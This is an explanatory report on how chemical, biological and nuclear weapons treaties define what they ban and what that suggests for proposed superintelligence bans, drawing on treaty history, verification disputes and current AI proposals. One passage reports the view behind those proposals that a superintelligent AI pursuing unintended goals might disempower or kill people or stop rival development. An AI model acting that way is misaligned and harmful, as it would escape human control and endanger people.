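# Chemical, Biological and Nuclear Treaty Definitions as Models for a Ban on Superintelligence

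## What does a ban on a technology have to define?

International law prohibits several kinds of weapon outright, including chemical and biological weapons, and forbids most countries to acquire nuclear ones. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed a similar ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Like every weapons treaty, such a ban would need a definition that people can apply to specific objects at specific sites. The drafters of the weapons treaties could examine existing weapons, but the drafters of a superintelligence ban would have to define something that does not exist yet.

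Developers, inspectors and judges use the definition at different times. Developers need to know in advance which projects to drop. Inspectors need something they can look at, count or measure while the work is under way. Judges have to decide afterwards whether what a defendant made falls under the definition. Wording that suits one of them may be useless to another. The term "chemical weapon" is clear enough to a general, but an inspector in a chemical plant sees tanks, pipes and drums, which look the same whatever their owner intends to do with them.

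Banned weapons are made from materials that also have lawful uses, which lawyers and arms controllers call dual-use. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but German troops also used it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. Doctors inject minute doses of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, and several states have produced the same toxin as a weapon. Enriched uranium is used in both power stations and nuclear weapons. No government would sign a treaty that denied these materials to its hospitals and utilities, so the drafters had to separate permitted from prohibited activities within ordinary industries.

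AI has the same feature, since the chips and data centres that might one day produce a superintelligent system also run today's commercial products. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes that inspectors monitor AI chips. They would first check whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one, because the hardware is identical in both cases.

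### Four ways of drawing the line

Weapons law has drawn the line in four ways.

One way to define a banned technology is by its purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone holds it to poison people.

A ban can also define what it covers with a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention has annexed schedules of named chemicals, including the nerve agent sarin, and anyone who makes or keeps a scheduled chemical is subject to special limits and reporting duties.

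A line can also be drawn at a certain amount of a key material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that one explosive device could be made. It uses these figures to decide how thoroughly and how soon to inspect, but holding 8 kilograms is not in itself an offence.

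The last way to define a banned technology is by what the finished product can do, which is called a capability definition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, bars most of its members from acquiring any nuclear explosive device, even one intended only for digging a canal.

In practice, drafters combine these designs because each has a weakness that another can partly cover. The chemical convention has both a purpose rule and lists of chemicals, and the nuclear regime bans the device and also counts material.

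### Three tests

To compare the designs, and later to try them on AI, it helps to put the same questions to each.

A ban's definition has to cover new variants of the technology, which a list of named substances does not do. Some people will alter a product just enough to fall outside the wording. Others will innocently develop something the wording misses, because the field has moved in a direction the drafters could not foresee.

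A ban's definitions affect whether anyone can check compliance, which matters most between governments that distrust one another. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would not rely on each other's word, so they build much of their draft around verification. Compliance is hard to check when a definition depends on a person's state of mind, and easier when it depends on the quantity of a material, provided inspectors can find the material.

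A ban's definition should also spare lawful work, and backers of the AI proposals all say that theirs would. The campaigners behind the Statement on Superintelligence want to keep AI tools for health, energy and education. The congressman sponsoring the American bill has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues aim to preserve access to current AI applications. These intentions, even if sincere, don't guarantee that the legal wording would protect such work.

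The tests conflict. Broad wording is the surest way to cover every future variant, but it also covers lawful work. A narrow, measurable rule is easier for industry to follow and inspectors to check, but it leaves gaps. None of the weapons treaties passes all three tests with one definition, and an AI ban is unlikely to do so either.

### The three treaties

The treaties that supply the models date from the Cold War and the years just after it.

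| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Members | Inspecting body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1970 | about 190 | IAEA |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1975 | about 190 | none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 1997 | 193 | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain that bans nuclear weapons for only some of its members. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire any, and they accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. The IAEA dates from 1957, more than a decade before the treaty gave it this job. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea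 announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapon. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile use. The treaty has never had an inspectorate, only a small support unit in Geneva that helps with meetings and paperwork. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

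Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention knew about that gap and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect military sites and civilian chemical plants. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under observation. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

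The biological and chemical weapons conventions are useful to compare because their basic definitions are similar but their provisions for verification are very different. Where one has worked better than the other, the wording of the definitions alone is unlikely to be the reason.

### The proposals for AI

This report applies the designs to three documents: a one-sentence public statement, a draft international agreement and an American bill. All three describe superintelligence by what a system could do, though in different words.

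All three have supporters who fear such a system even when its makers mean no harm, because engineers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets billions of internal numbers, and nobody can reliably identify a goal from those numbers or adjust them to give the model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues argue that a system able to outmanoeuvre people, and pursuing a goal that does not provide for human survival, might therefore disempower or kill them as a side effect, or to stop them from building competitors.

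**The Statement on Superintelligence.** The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. In its single sentence, signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists a varied group of initial signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on launch day. By mid-2026, its page of open letters showed the figure 134,015 beside the Statement, presumably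 the number of signatures by then.

The Statement is not binding, and Silicon Valley did not heed the same institute's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025). The Statement also offers little basis for a legal text, since its one sentence does not define superintelligence (the press release does) or specify who would certify a scientific consensus or measure public consent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the drafters of any law would have to define both the forbidden system and the proof of safety required to permit it.

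In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft agreement already mentioned. MIRI is a research organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The draft comes with a full example text, a commentary and notes on how it relates to existing agreements, which makes it the closest thing in the AI field to a treaty that diplomats could edit.

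Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until it is safe to build, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. An executive council, at first made up of only those two countries, would govern it. The coalition would cap training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want nearly universal membership because they think a halt by a few countries would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

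They acknowledge that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also grant that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but argue that this one is an exception. The document is still a research institute's proposal. In 2025, they wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist, and they offered a staged version that governments could build up to.

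**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, an American bill, is the only one of the three before a legislature. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. In the Senate it is S. 5493.

The Casar-Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release, and the department would work with the State Department towards international agreements. The bill would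 also ban systems that show any one of several "precursor" traits. Here, "precursor" means a characteristic thought to lead towards superintelligence, not a chemical ingredient.

The penalties are severe enough that a judge would care about the wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, lists up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares these with the existing punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant to break the law. Its larger objection, which is the "lawful work" test in its plainest form, is that the bill would outlaw systems already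 in use, judging by the sponsors' own description of what those systems can do. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but the objection rests on the bill's text and the sponsors' press release.

Opinion on the bill cuts across the divide between the industry and its critics. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares much of the sponsors' worry, praised the sponsors for pressing Congress to act but asked for "a more measured approach".

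Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported on 2 December 2026 that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders made the declaration from the Senate floor that day, but it changed no law, since only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce this one in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. That improves its chances of a hearing, but to become law it would still ordinarily need the signature of President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

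In an interview released on 11 November, Casar floated a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought that some Republicans might support it. The shorter bill would still need to define what it bans. When asked how the narrower ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, but Reason found that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

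## How do the chemical and biological conventions ban weapons by purpose?

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both define weapons by purpose rather than by name. Under their general-purpose criterion, a chemical or biological agent counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers and diplomats regularly use the term, which appears in neither treaty and is unrelated to "general-purpose AI". *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, written for a British parliamentary committee around 2000, even argues that the chemical convention prohibits certain purposes people might have for chemicals, and does not prohibit chemical weapons at all.

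### The chemical convention, clause by clause

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, divides chemical weapons into three parts: toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions designed to do harm by releasing them, and equipment designed for use with those munitions. Each part counts as a chemical weapon on its own, so a drum of sarin is one even if its owner has no shell to put it in, and so is an empty shell designed for sarin. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, gas-filled bombs, which most people picture, are only a small portion of what the convention bans.

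The chemical convention defines toxic chemicals broadly, as any chemicals whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The definition sets no minimum strength and covers both natural and manufactured substances. A chemical precursor is any reactant used at any stage in making a toxic chemical. A ban on everything these definitions cover would outlaw chlorine, many pesticides and many of the drugs in any hospital pharmacy.

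The rest of the sentence rescues them. Toxic chemicals and precursors are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and Article II.9 sets out what those purposes are:

- Peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine.
- Protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. Someone has to test the gas masks.
- Military purposes that do not depend on poisoning anyone. An air force may store a toxic rocket fuel, because it wants the fuel for thrust.
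- Law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The list of permitted purposes is closed, although the peaceful group within it is open-ended because it ends with "other peaceful purposes". Deterrence is not on the list, so a government cannot keep nerve agent in reserve to discourage an enemy from using it first.

Even for a permitted purpose, the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so outsiders can compare a stockpile with the purpose its owner claims. For example, a plastics manufacturer has a use for phosgene, a First World War weapon that is now an industrial ingredient, but not for sarin. If an army laboratory said that it held mustard gas to test protective clothing, a few kilograms would be believable, but not a hundred tonnes. Experts examined this case for the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted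 by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) and found that testing a mask takes an insignificant amount of poison and that even field trials take extremely little compared with an attack.

An owner must meet both conditions, and even a sincere owner can fail the second. If a laboratory director honestly wants to test masks but has accumulated far more agent than the tests could use, the exception does not cover the stock.

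The order of the clauses also matters, because Article II first counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon and then exempts those with a permitted purpose. A warehouse full of toxic material with no known purpose therefore contains chemical weapons. If the drafters had instead defined chemical weapons as chemicals that someone intends to use as weapons, the definition would have covered most of the same cases, but the material in the warehouse would be lawful until somebody uncovered a hostile plan.

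This default classifies chemicals, though, and doesn't settle who has to prove what. Under Article II, no particular factory owner is presumed guilty, and a government that accuses another still has to persuade the other members. The default does make it legitimate to ask what any toxic chemical, anywhere, is for. It also gives governments work to do at home. Perry Robinson points to Article VI.2, which requires each member to ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory exist only for permitted purposes, whoever owns them.

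### The biological convention's shorter version

The whole of the older biological convention is barely half as long as one article of the chemical convention, as Tuzmukhamedov points out in a 2021 legal introduction written for the United Nations. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A prophylactic purpose is one that prevents disease, such as making a vaccine. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

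The logic is the same as in the chemical convention, but the wording differs in several places.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What starts inside the ban | Toxic chemicals and their precursors, with a definition of each | Biological agents and toxins, with no definition of either |
| What takes an item out | An intended purpose that the treaty permits, plus matching types and quantities | A peaceful justification for the types and quantities |
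| Permitted purposes | Four groups, in a closed list | Prophylactic, protective and "other peaceful purposes" |
| Police use | Permitted | Not mentioned |
| Victims | Humans and animals | Not specified, so agents that attack crops are covered |
| Use in war | Banned in express words | Banned by interpretation |

The chemical convention's test depends on what the holder intends, while the biological convention's test depends on whether a justification exists. On paper the second test is more objective, because it can be applied to a freezer full of cultures without judging the intent of the person who filled it. In practice the difference is small, because the chemical convention also has a condition on types and quantities.

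The biological convention leaves more to judgement. Tuzmukhamedov finds that it names a few "peaceful purposes" but never defines the term. Vaccines, antidotes, filters and protective clothing plainly qualify, and another article adds the prevention of disease. Each government decides for itself what else counts, at least until another government objects.

Quantity is also a poorer guide in biology than in chemistry. Bacteria can reproduce, unlike chemical agents such as sarin, so the amount a laboratory holds today is little indication of how much it will have in a month. Toxins are not alive and don't reproduce either, and Perry Robinson notes that they also fall under the chemical convention's criterion.

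The last row of the table reflects an odd gap in Article I of the biological convention, which lists developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining, but not using. Members closed the gap by agreeing at three of the treaty's five-yearly review conferences that using biological agents for anything other than peaceful purposes would violate Article I.

### Where the criterion came from

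The rule grew out of a failed attempt to regulate trade. In May 1925, at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the American delegate, Senator Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poisonous gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". The delegates liked the idea. A French colonel then asked for a definition that would separate gases with only military uses from those that also had civilian uses, and the conference referred the question to scientists. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes the debate, drawing on the conference records.

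One of the scientists, André Mayer of the Collège de France, reported that most of the substances were common materials that industry made in bulk, and he saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. An American professor warned that a chemical works could switch to war production almost overnight. The Italian general who reported for the technical committee concluded that a trade ban was unworkable in most cases and would leave countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to countries that had one.

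The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 bans the use of gas in war and, at Poland's suggestion, bacteriological warfare, but it left governments free to make and store these weapons. It covers "poisonous or other gases" and "analogous" liquids, materials and devices. The words "or other" and "analogous" were an attempt to cover weapons that nobody had invented yet. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the Protocol worked as a contract. If one side in a war broke it, the other could retaliate in kind, and many governments wrote that into their ratifications.

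The result was modest, but the later conventions could hardly have worked without it, because a rule that bans weapons by purpose needs a forbidden purpose to refer to. As long as gas warfare was legal, a factory filling gas shells had a lawful purpose. Japan's ambassador made a similar point in 1925, when he observed that an export ban implied that using these weapons already violated international law.

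In May 1932, a special committee of League experts from fourteen countries considered how to define chemical weapons at the disarmament conference. The League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932) contains most of the modern criterion. The committee observed that chemicals, unlike guns, become means of warfare only when people use them that way. It decided against listing substances by composition because the definition had to cover those "which might be discovered subsequently". Instead, it used harmful effects on living creatures as its test and declined to distinguish between degrees of harm.

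The committee gave reasons for that refusal. Leaving out the milder gases would weaken the ban. Soldiers under attack might not be able to tell which gas they were breathing, so an army could honestly accuse its enemy of using a forbidden gas when the enemy had used a permitted one. Ranking gases by harmfulness would also be slow and difficult, and the ranking would need constant updating. The committee also had to keep its broad wording from banning ordinary military activities, so it excluded the fumes that explosives give off incidentally, harmless smoke screens, and the disinfectants and medicines an army needs to care for its own troops.

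The Soviet delegation complained that the committee had mostly restated the 1925 ban on use, when the important thing was to stop countries preparing for chemical warfare in peacetime. A British draft treaty of March 1933 partly addressed that complaint. The relevant article, reproduced by Zanders (2015) in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, banned the possession of substances and appliances suited only to chemical warfare, apart from small amounts for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. It banned the possession of those with both peaceful and military uses only if there was "intent to use them in violation" of the treaty.

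The British draft of 1933 treated dual-use chemicals as lawful unless someone intended to misuse them. The 1993 convention reversed that default by treating them as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. The conference considering the British draft ended without a treaty, so its wording was never tested in a real dispute.

Governments returned to the subject in the 1960s. Talks in Geneva had stalled over whether to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, so Britain tried to deal with biological weapons first. Its working paper on microbiological warfare is dated 6 August 1968 (CBW Events, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*). Britain followed it with a full draft convention and a draft Security Council resolution on 10 July 1969, as the disarmament minister Fred Mulley told the Commons (Hansard, 1969).

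The British draft's definition survived the negotiations better than its means of enforcement. The Soviet Union tabled its own version in March 1971, and that August the Soviet and American delegations introduced separate but identical texts. In Hansard (1971), the minister Joseph Godber said the result covered much the same ground as the British draft but stemmed directly from the Soviet one. A member of Parliament was already asking him to restore a provision that had been dropped, under which the UN Secretary-General would automatically have investigated any complaint of a biological attack on a state.

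The negotiators of the chemical convention later copied the ban by purpose from the biological one. Perry Robinson gives two reasons. Many chemicals have both military and peaceful uses, so a treaty could ban only certain uses of them. And a treaty that listed substances would have tied the ban to the technology of the year it was signed. Scientists had raised both objections in 1925, almost seventy years before the chemical convention opened for signature, and experts repeated them in 1932. The convention also has schedules of chemicals, but they don't define the scope of the ban.

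### Chlorine, CS and an unknown agent

Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and waterworks and plastics manufacturers buy it by the tonne. It still counts as a toxic chemical because it can kill anyone who breathes enough of it, so by default it falls under the definition of a chemical weapon. A water company's stock is exempt because disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose and the amount matches the volume of water to be treated.

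Investigators from the OPCW concluded in 2023 that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on residential buildings in the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The gas was the same as the chlorine used at a waterworks. It became a chemical weapon when someone set it aside for the attack, so the violation began before the helicopter took off. A ban based on a list of chemicals would have had to either prohibit chlorine everywhere or leave it out. The purpose rule let members ban chlorine as a weapon and still use it to treat water, but an inspector who sampled those cylinders a week before the attack would have learned only that they contained chlorine.

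**CS** is the irritant in most police tear gas. The convention classes it as a riot-control agent, a chemical not listed in the convention's schedules that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects soon wear off. Police may use CS because law enforcement is a permitted purpose. Armies may also carry it for riots, but Article I.5 forbids members to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". This compromise dates to 1932. One delegation argued that police tear gas could save lives, and the League committee agreed but insisted that the ban still cover tear gas in war.

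Police can use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it in war, even though they may use deadlier weapons on each other. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024), Fernando Arias explained that tear gas can drive soldiers out of their trenches to be shot.

Arias was answering critics of an OPCW mission to Ukraine. Ukrainian experts had handed over samples with documents, photographs and videos, and OPCW staff checked the metadata to confirm when and where the samples had been collected. Independent laboratories then analyzed the samples. The mission concluded that a grenade containing CS had been found on the front line. Its mandate was limited to identifying the grenade and its contents, because that was all Ukraine had requested. At that point nobody had asked the OPCW to establish whether anyone had used the grenade,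 or who.

Chemistry reveals even less about the purpose of CS than about the purpose of chlorine, because the compound is the same in a police store and in a trench, and the grenade may be too. The place points to a forbidden purpose, but even that can be disputed. Vivdych (2026) describes one such dispute in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. In November 2026 Ukraine presented a 79-page investigation blaming Russian troops for the attack. The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, and 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Russia's envoy claimed that the investigation rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Both countries belong to the convention, and they can disagree about what happened without disputing what the definition means.

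The purpose criterion was built to cover agents that nobody has seen before. Suppose a chemist makes a new, extremely poisonous compound that no government has listed and no inspector can test for. It is still a toxic chemical under the chemical convention, because the definition depends on what the compound does to living things. A drug company can lawfully keep a few grams for research, but if an army orders a tonne and cannot give a permitted reason, the compound is a chemical weapon, without any amendment to the treaty. The biological convention also covers new agents, since it applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which would include an organism designed from scratch.

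A chemical can be covered by the ban and still go undetected, however. Perry Robinson worried that the OPCW might miss chemicals outside its schedules, because members have to declare and open to routine inspection only the chemicals on them. National governments are responsible for monitoring everything else. Perry Robinson thought Britain took that responsibility more seriously than any other country, yet the British authority's annual report for 1998 did not expressly mention the criterion.

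### Working out what someone intends

The purpose rule covers new variants and allows lawful work, but it makes compliance harder to check because investigators have to infer purpose from what they can see.

The questionnaire behind the League of Nations reply of December 1932 described a system in which anyone could make and store chemicals freely and only the intention to use them in war was illegal. It asked the experts which facts would reveal that intention. It suggested abnormally large output, abnormal stocks and the nature of any government involvement in running the factory, and investigators still look for much the same things.

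**Quantity** is the only one of these clues that both conventions write into the definition. It works best where the innocent use requires only a small amount. The 1932 experts found that testing masks takes so little poison that a large stock is hard to explain away. They also found that industry routinely handled far more of some poisonous substances than those tests required. Quantity is a weaker clue for those substances. A few extra tonnes of chlorine would not stand out at a large chemical works, but they could do a great deal of harm.

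**Packaging and delivery equipment** can be stronger evidence of purpose. Chlorine meant for disinfecting water is not packed in artillery shells, for example. Both conventions ban purpose-built munitions separately, so an investigator who finds one doesn't need to find the agent. But equipment is not always a dependable clue. The 1932 experts reported that most gas shells in the First World War were of ordinary types, that the special ones differed only slightly and could also hold lawful smoke, and that armies had released gas clouds from ordinary commercial cylinders. The cylinders at Douma are a later example of this practice. Gas masks are even weaker evidence, because an attacking force may need them, but so do its victims and workers in many industries.

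**Secrecy** raises suspicion, particularly when a government hides a site it should have declared. Secrecy alone is weak evidence, because companies keep secrets for commercial reasons. In 1932 private firms were already doing much of the research into protection against poisons, and they kept it secret. The experts also noted that if a treaty restricted only state laboratories, a government could give the work to a private one.

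**The lack of a civil explanation** often connects the other clues. The chemical convention turns part of this purpose test into a number. Under Article II, a plant counts as a weapons production facility if it makes the most tightly controlled chemicals, or if it is equipped to make any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Inspectors can apply the second test without judging the manager's motives, by asking who buys the product, what the buyers do with it and how much they need, and then checking the answers against invoices and shipping records. A plant that makes such a chemical as an unavoidable by-product is exempt if the chemical is no more than 3 per cent of the total product and the plant accepts declaration and inspection.

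Each of these clues can have an innocent explanation. A company may be secretive, a warehouse may be overstocked because sales fell, and a defence laboratory may need a strange compound to design a detector for it. These explanations become harder to believe when an owner needs several at once. If a plant had no customers, a military budget, a stock of unmarked shells and a product that no farmer or doctor had ever ordered, a government accusing its owner would not need a confession or a written plan.

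## Where has the purpose rule been evaded or disputed?

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union committed the largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was a depositary, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official texts. Within about two years of signing the convention in 1972, it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made civilian vaccines and drugs. Some of them did make medicines, but Biopreparat's scientists also developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons, and the defence ministry ran its own laboratories. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

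The cover gave these sites a civilian explanation, which weapons plants usually lack. A vaccine institute has good reasons to own fermenters, keep dangerous cultures and dress its staff in protective suits. The quantity of agent at a site was not much help in identifying weapons work either. Drawing on years as an American negotiator, Ward (2004) explains in *The BWC Protocol* that a state no longer has to stockpile biological agents, because it can take over lawful factories and grow what it needs once it has decided to attack.

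In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was plausible because people can catch anthrax from infected animals. The American government suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site. No treaty member complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

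President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been offensive work at Sverdlovsk. Two years later a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published a study that found most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound on one day in early April. Russian diplomats nevertheless went back to the tainted-meat story in the arms control talks of the 1990s, as Ward recalls.

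The treaty's wording was not at fault, since no reading of Article I allows a government to prepare anthrax for use in war. The Soviet government's efforts to hide the work suggest that it knew the work was prohibited. The problem was that the other members had no way to test the cover story. The definition adds to that difficulty because it makes legality depend on a justification, and outsiders can't tell whether the justification is false until they can check the records and question the staff. Under an agreement of September 1992, British and American teams visited some of the civilian institutes, but Russia never let them into the military ones.

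### American biodefence projects

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reported on three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, containing no live agent, to learn how the weapon would behave. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory from equipment on the open market, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had made only harmless microbes in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it.

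The US government called all three defensive, and Article I allows members to hold agents for protective purposes. The anthrax plan fits that exception best, since testing a vaccine against a strain requires having some of it. The bomb is harder to defend because a separate paragraph of Article I bans weapons and means of delivery designed for hostile use, with no exception for protection. According to the newspaper, some officials in the Clinton administration had argued that a bomb was a bomb whatever the reason for building it, while the CIA insisted that the tests were lawful because they were defensive. The text can support either side, depending on whether "designed" refers to the Soviet original, which was meant for war, or the American copy, which was meant for a laboratory.

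The definition is weak because it sets no upper limit on "protective" work. A laboratory assessing a threat has a reason to build it, and that work looks much like the early stages of a weapons programme. If Russia had built the same three things, the United States would probably have cited them as evidence of a violation.

Diplomats had already tried to define biodefence. From 1995 to 2001, the Ad Hoc Group worked on a protocol to add declarations and inspections to the biological convention. Its *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) contains a draft definition, still in the square brackets that mark disputed wording. It describes a defence programme as one that detects and assesses the impact of hostile use of germs or toxins and tries to prevent or reduce that impact. This definition would not have settled the argument over the bomb, because building one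 is a way of assessing its impact.

The delegations argued more about openness. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reported that the United States, citing national security, wanted to declare only its research and development. Others thought the line between lawful and forbidden work was so thin that members should declare everything. The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed that members summarise their research, development, testing and evaluation. They would also list the larger laboratories working on subjects such as virulence, roughly those with more than 15 staff, and in some cases much smaller ones. France wanted the declarations to go further and perhaps include production.

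The purpose rule still sets some limits on biodefence. A defence programme might need one copy of a bomb but could hardly justify a thousand. A stricter limit set in advance would probably have forbidden testing vaccines against agents an enemy really had. On this view, the United States was at fault for keeping the projects secret. Critics complained that it had left them out of the voluntary declarations that members exchange each year. Other governments learned of them from a newspaper, six weeks after Washington had rejected the protocol.

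### The Moscow theatre siege and the 2021 decision

The chemical convention's exemption for law enforcement has a similar problem. On 23 October 2002, about 40 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. Early on 26 October, Russian security forces filled the building with an aerosol that knocked out most of the people in it, then stormed it and killed the militants. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the chemical and from slow or poor medical care. The commanders had not told the doctors outside what the chemical was. On 30 October, the health minister said it was based on a derivative of fentanyl, an opioid used in surgery, but did not name the compound.

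Russia could claim a permitted purpose, because Article II.9 exempts law enforcement "including domestic riot control", and freeing hostages from armed kidnappers is law enforcement in the ordinary sense. The convention defines riot-control agents but not law enforcement. Some lawyers read the exemption as allowing police to use only tear gas and similar irritants. Others argue that the word "including" makes riot control just one part of law enforcement. They also cite the lethal injections that several American states use for executions, which few people would call chemical weapons.

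The broad reading worries arms controllers because an army could use a police stock of incapacitating aerosols, along with the devices for spreading them. The only limit is that types and quantities must fit the purpose, and the convention does not explain how to apply that to a hostage rescue. In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights judged the siege under the right to life rather than the convention. It accepted the decision to use the gas but found that Russia had violated that right by planning the rescue badly.

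The members of the chemical convention took 19 years to give their own answer. More than 50 countries, including Switzerland, submitted the draft, according to *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (Walker-Nederkoorn, 2021). The members adopted it on 1 December 2021. Under the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), police use of these chemicals as aerosols no longer counts as law enforcement for the purposes of the convention.

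The members based this on the type of chemical. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin when used as aerosols, because they spread unevenly, people respond to them differently and the police need them to work fast. In a crowded theatre, a dose that reliably disables the gunmen is likely to kill some of the hostages. The members also noted that munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm with these aerosols are chemical weapons.

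The decision does not list or define the chemicals, and it does not cover other ways of delivering them or their use in medicine and research. The states referred to past police operations that had killed people, but did not name the one in Moscow or judge whether Russia had broken the convention. They based the decision on the current state of science and asked the advisers to keep watching the field, so a safer compound could reopen the question.

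TASS, the Russian news agency, reported that the United States and its allies supported the decision and that Russia and some other countries voted against it. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that it conflicted with the convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, used in farming, pharmaceuticals and other fields. In 2020 Russia had asked for agreed definitions of the main terms, according to Dando (2020).

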